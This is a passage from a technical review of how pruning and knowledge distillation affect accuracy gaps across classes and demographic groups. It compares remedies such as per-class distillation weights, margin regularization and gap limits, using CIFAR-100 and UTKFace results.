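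Early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the best test accuracy, may increase the disparity. In the same experiments, it raised accuracy on UTKFace at 90% sparsity from 79.5% to 81.0% but also raised the largest excess gap on test images from 2.2 to 5.3 points, with wide variation between runs. The version with the best overall accuracy may not yet have recovered on small groups.

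### Changing what the teacher passes on

Distilling during pruning can help rare classes, and a temperature of about 10 can bring a student closer to its teacher class by class. Both depend on a teacher that handles the weak classes well. Lukasik and colleagues address the case where it doesn't by giving each class its own distillation weight. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$L = (1 - w_y)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\, p^{\text{student}}) + w_y\,\mathrm{CE}(p^{\text{teacher}},\, p^{\text{student}}) .$$

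The student is trained to follow the teacher closely on classes the teacher classifies reliably, and to depend more on the labels for other classes. Lukasik and colleagues measure the teacher's reliability on held-out images because a large teacher classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

Their second method sets a margin for each class, which is the amount by which the correct class's score must exceed the others. With a larger margin, training continues to adjust the student on a class even after it starts classifying examples of that class correctly. In many of their tests, the two methods improved results on the worst classes while keeping the overall gain from distillation. Performance on those classes can still be very poor. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, recall in the ten worst classes reached only 4.2%.

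Distillation can also affect demographic groups unequally. On a dataset of census records, Lukasik and colleagues found that distilling one random forest into another raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 for Black women. Setting weights for these groups requires knowing which records belong to each one.

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) proposes a training method that gives larger margins to classes whose images vary more in the network's internal features. The paper reports higher accuracy on hard classes, with no loss on easy ones, across seven datasets including ImageNet. The method is for training classifiers in general, so its value for pruned networks or small student networks still needs testing.

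Iofinova and colleagues propose criteria, calculated from the uncompressed network alone, that predict whether pruning will increase bias and which images are most likely to receive biased predictions. A developer could use these criteria to choose a lower sparsity, or to send the high-risk images to a larger network or a person. The second option protects accuracy on those images but offsets some of the savings from pruning.

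### Which remedies beat pruning less

| Remedy | Group labels in training | Do the weakest gain? | Compared with pruning less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecayed pruning | No | Spread narrows slightly | Smaller benefit |
| Equal losses | Yes | Sometimes; strong groups can lose heavily | Smaller benefit on CIFAR-100 |
| Weighted pruning loss | No | Yes, where pruning had widened the gap | Larger benefit, against a weak baseline |
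| Matching the original | No | Mostly preserves existing gaps | Unknown; one sparsity per network |
| Limit on excess gaps | Yes | Yes on UTKFace, unclear on CIFAR-100 | Depends on the dataset |
| Class weights for the teacher | Yes | Often | Does not apply; the student's size is fixed |

CIFAR-100 allows the most direct comparison because Hashemizadeh and colleagues tested the same network on it at three sparsities. The total number of points the hardest-hit class lost is the average loss plus the largest excess gap.

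| Network | Test accuracy | Loss for the hardest-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| 95% sparsity, usual fine-tuning | 62.6% | 25.6 points |
| 95%, equal losses | 62.8% | 24.6 points |
| 95%, limit on excess gaps | 62.7% | 24.7 points |
| 92.5%, usual fine-tuning | 64.9% | 22.0 points |
| 90%, usual fine-tuning | 66.7% | 18.8 points |

The two remedies improve accuracy on the hardest-hit class by about one point, while stopping at 90% sparsity improves it by nearly seven and raises overall accuracy by four. The lighter pruning keeps 1.8 times as many parameters, but it is clearly the better choice if the device has room for them.

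The limit works better on UTKFace. At 92.5% sparsity, it gave the two weakest groups, Indian and Others, 76.3% and 31.8% recall, compared with 74.9% and 31.0% for ordinary pruning to only 85%. Here a developer can get a smaller network without lowering recall for those groups, but recall for the other three was 1.4 to 2.1 points lower than with the lighter pruning.

Undecayed pruning reduces the disparity less than modestly lowering the sparsity does. At 98% sparsity, it lowered the standard deviation of recall from 11.9 to 10.2 points, but magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity gave 7.9. Undecayed pruning is still useful when the model's size is fixed, because it takes little extra effort.

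The weighted pruning loss appears to outperform the usual loss by a wide margin, but some of the benefit may come from better retraining, which ordinary distillation might also provide. With the weighted loss, a ResNet-18 reduced to 9.8 million operations ranked men's hair colour better than one with 107 million operations and the usual loss (0.897 against 0.870). But when Meyer and Wong removed filters at random, the baseline's score for men rose from 0.840 at 138 million operations to 0.901 at 7 million. A network that improves as it loses most of its remaining filters was probably not retrained well. Each figure also averages only three runs.
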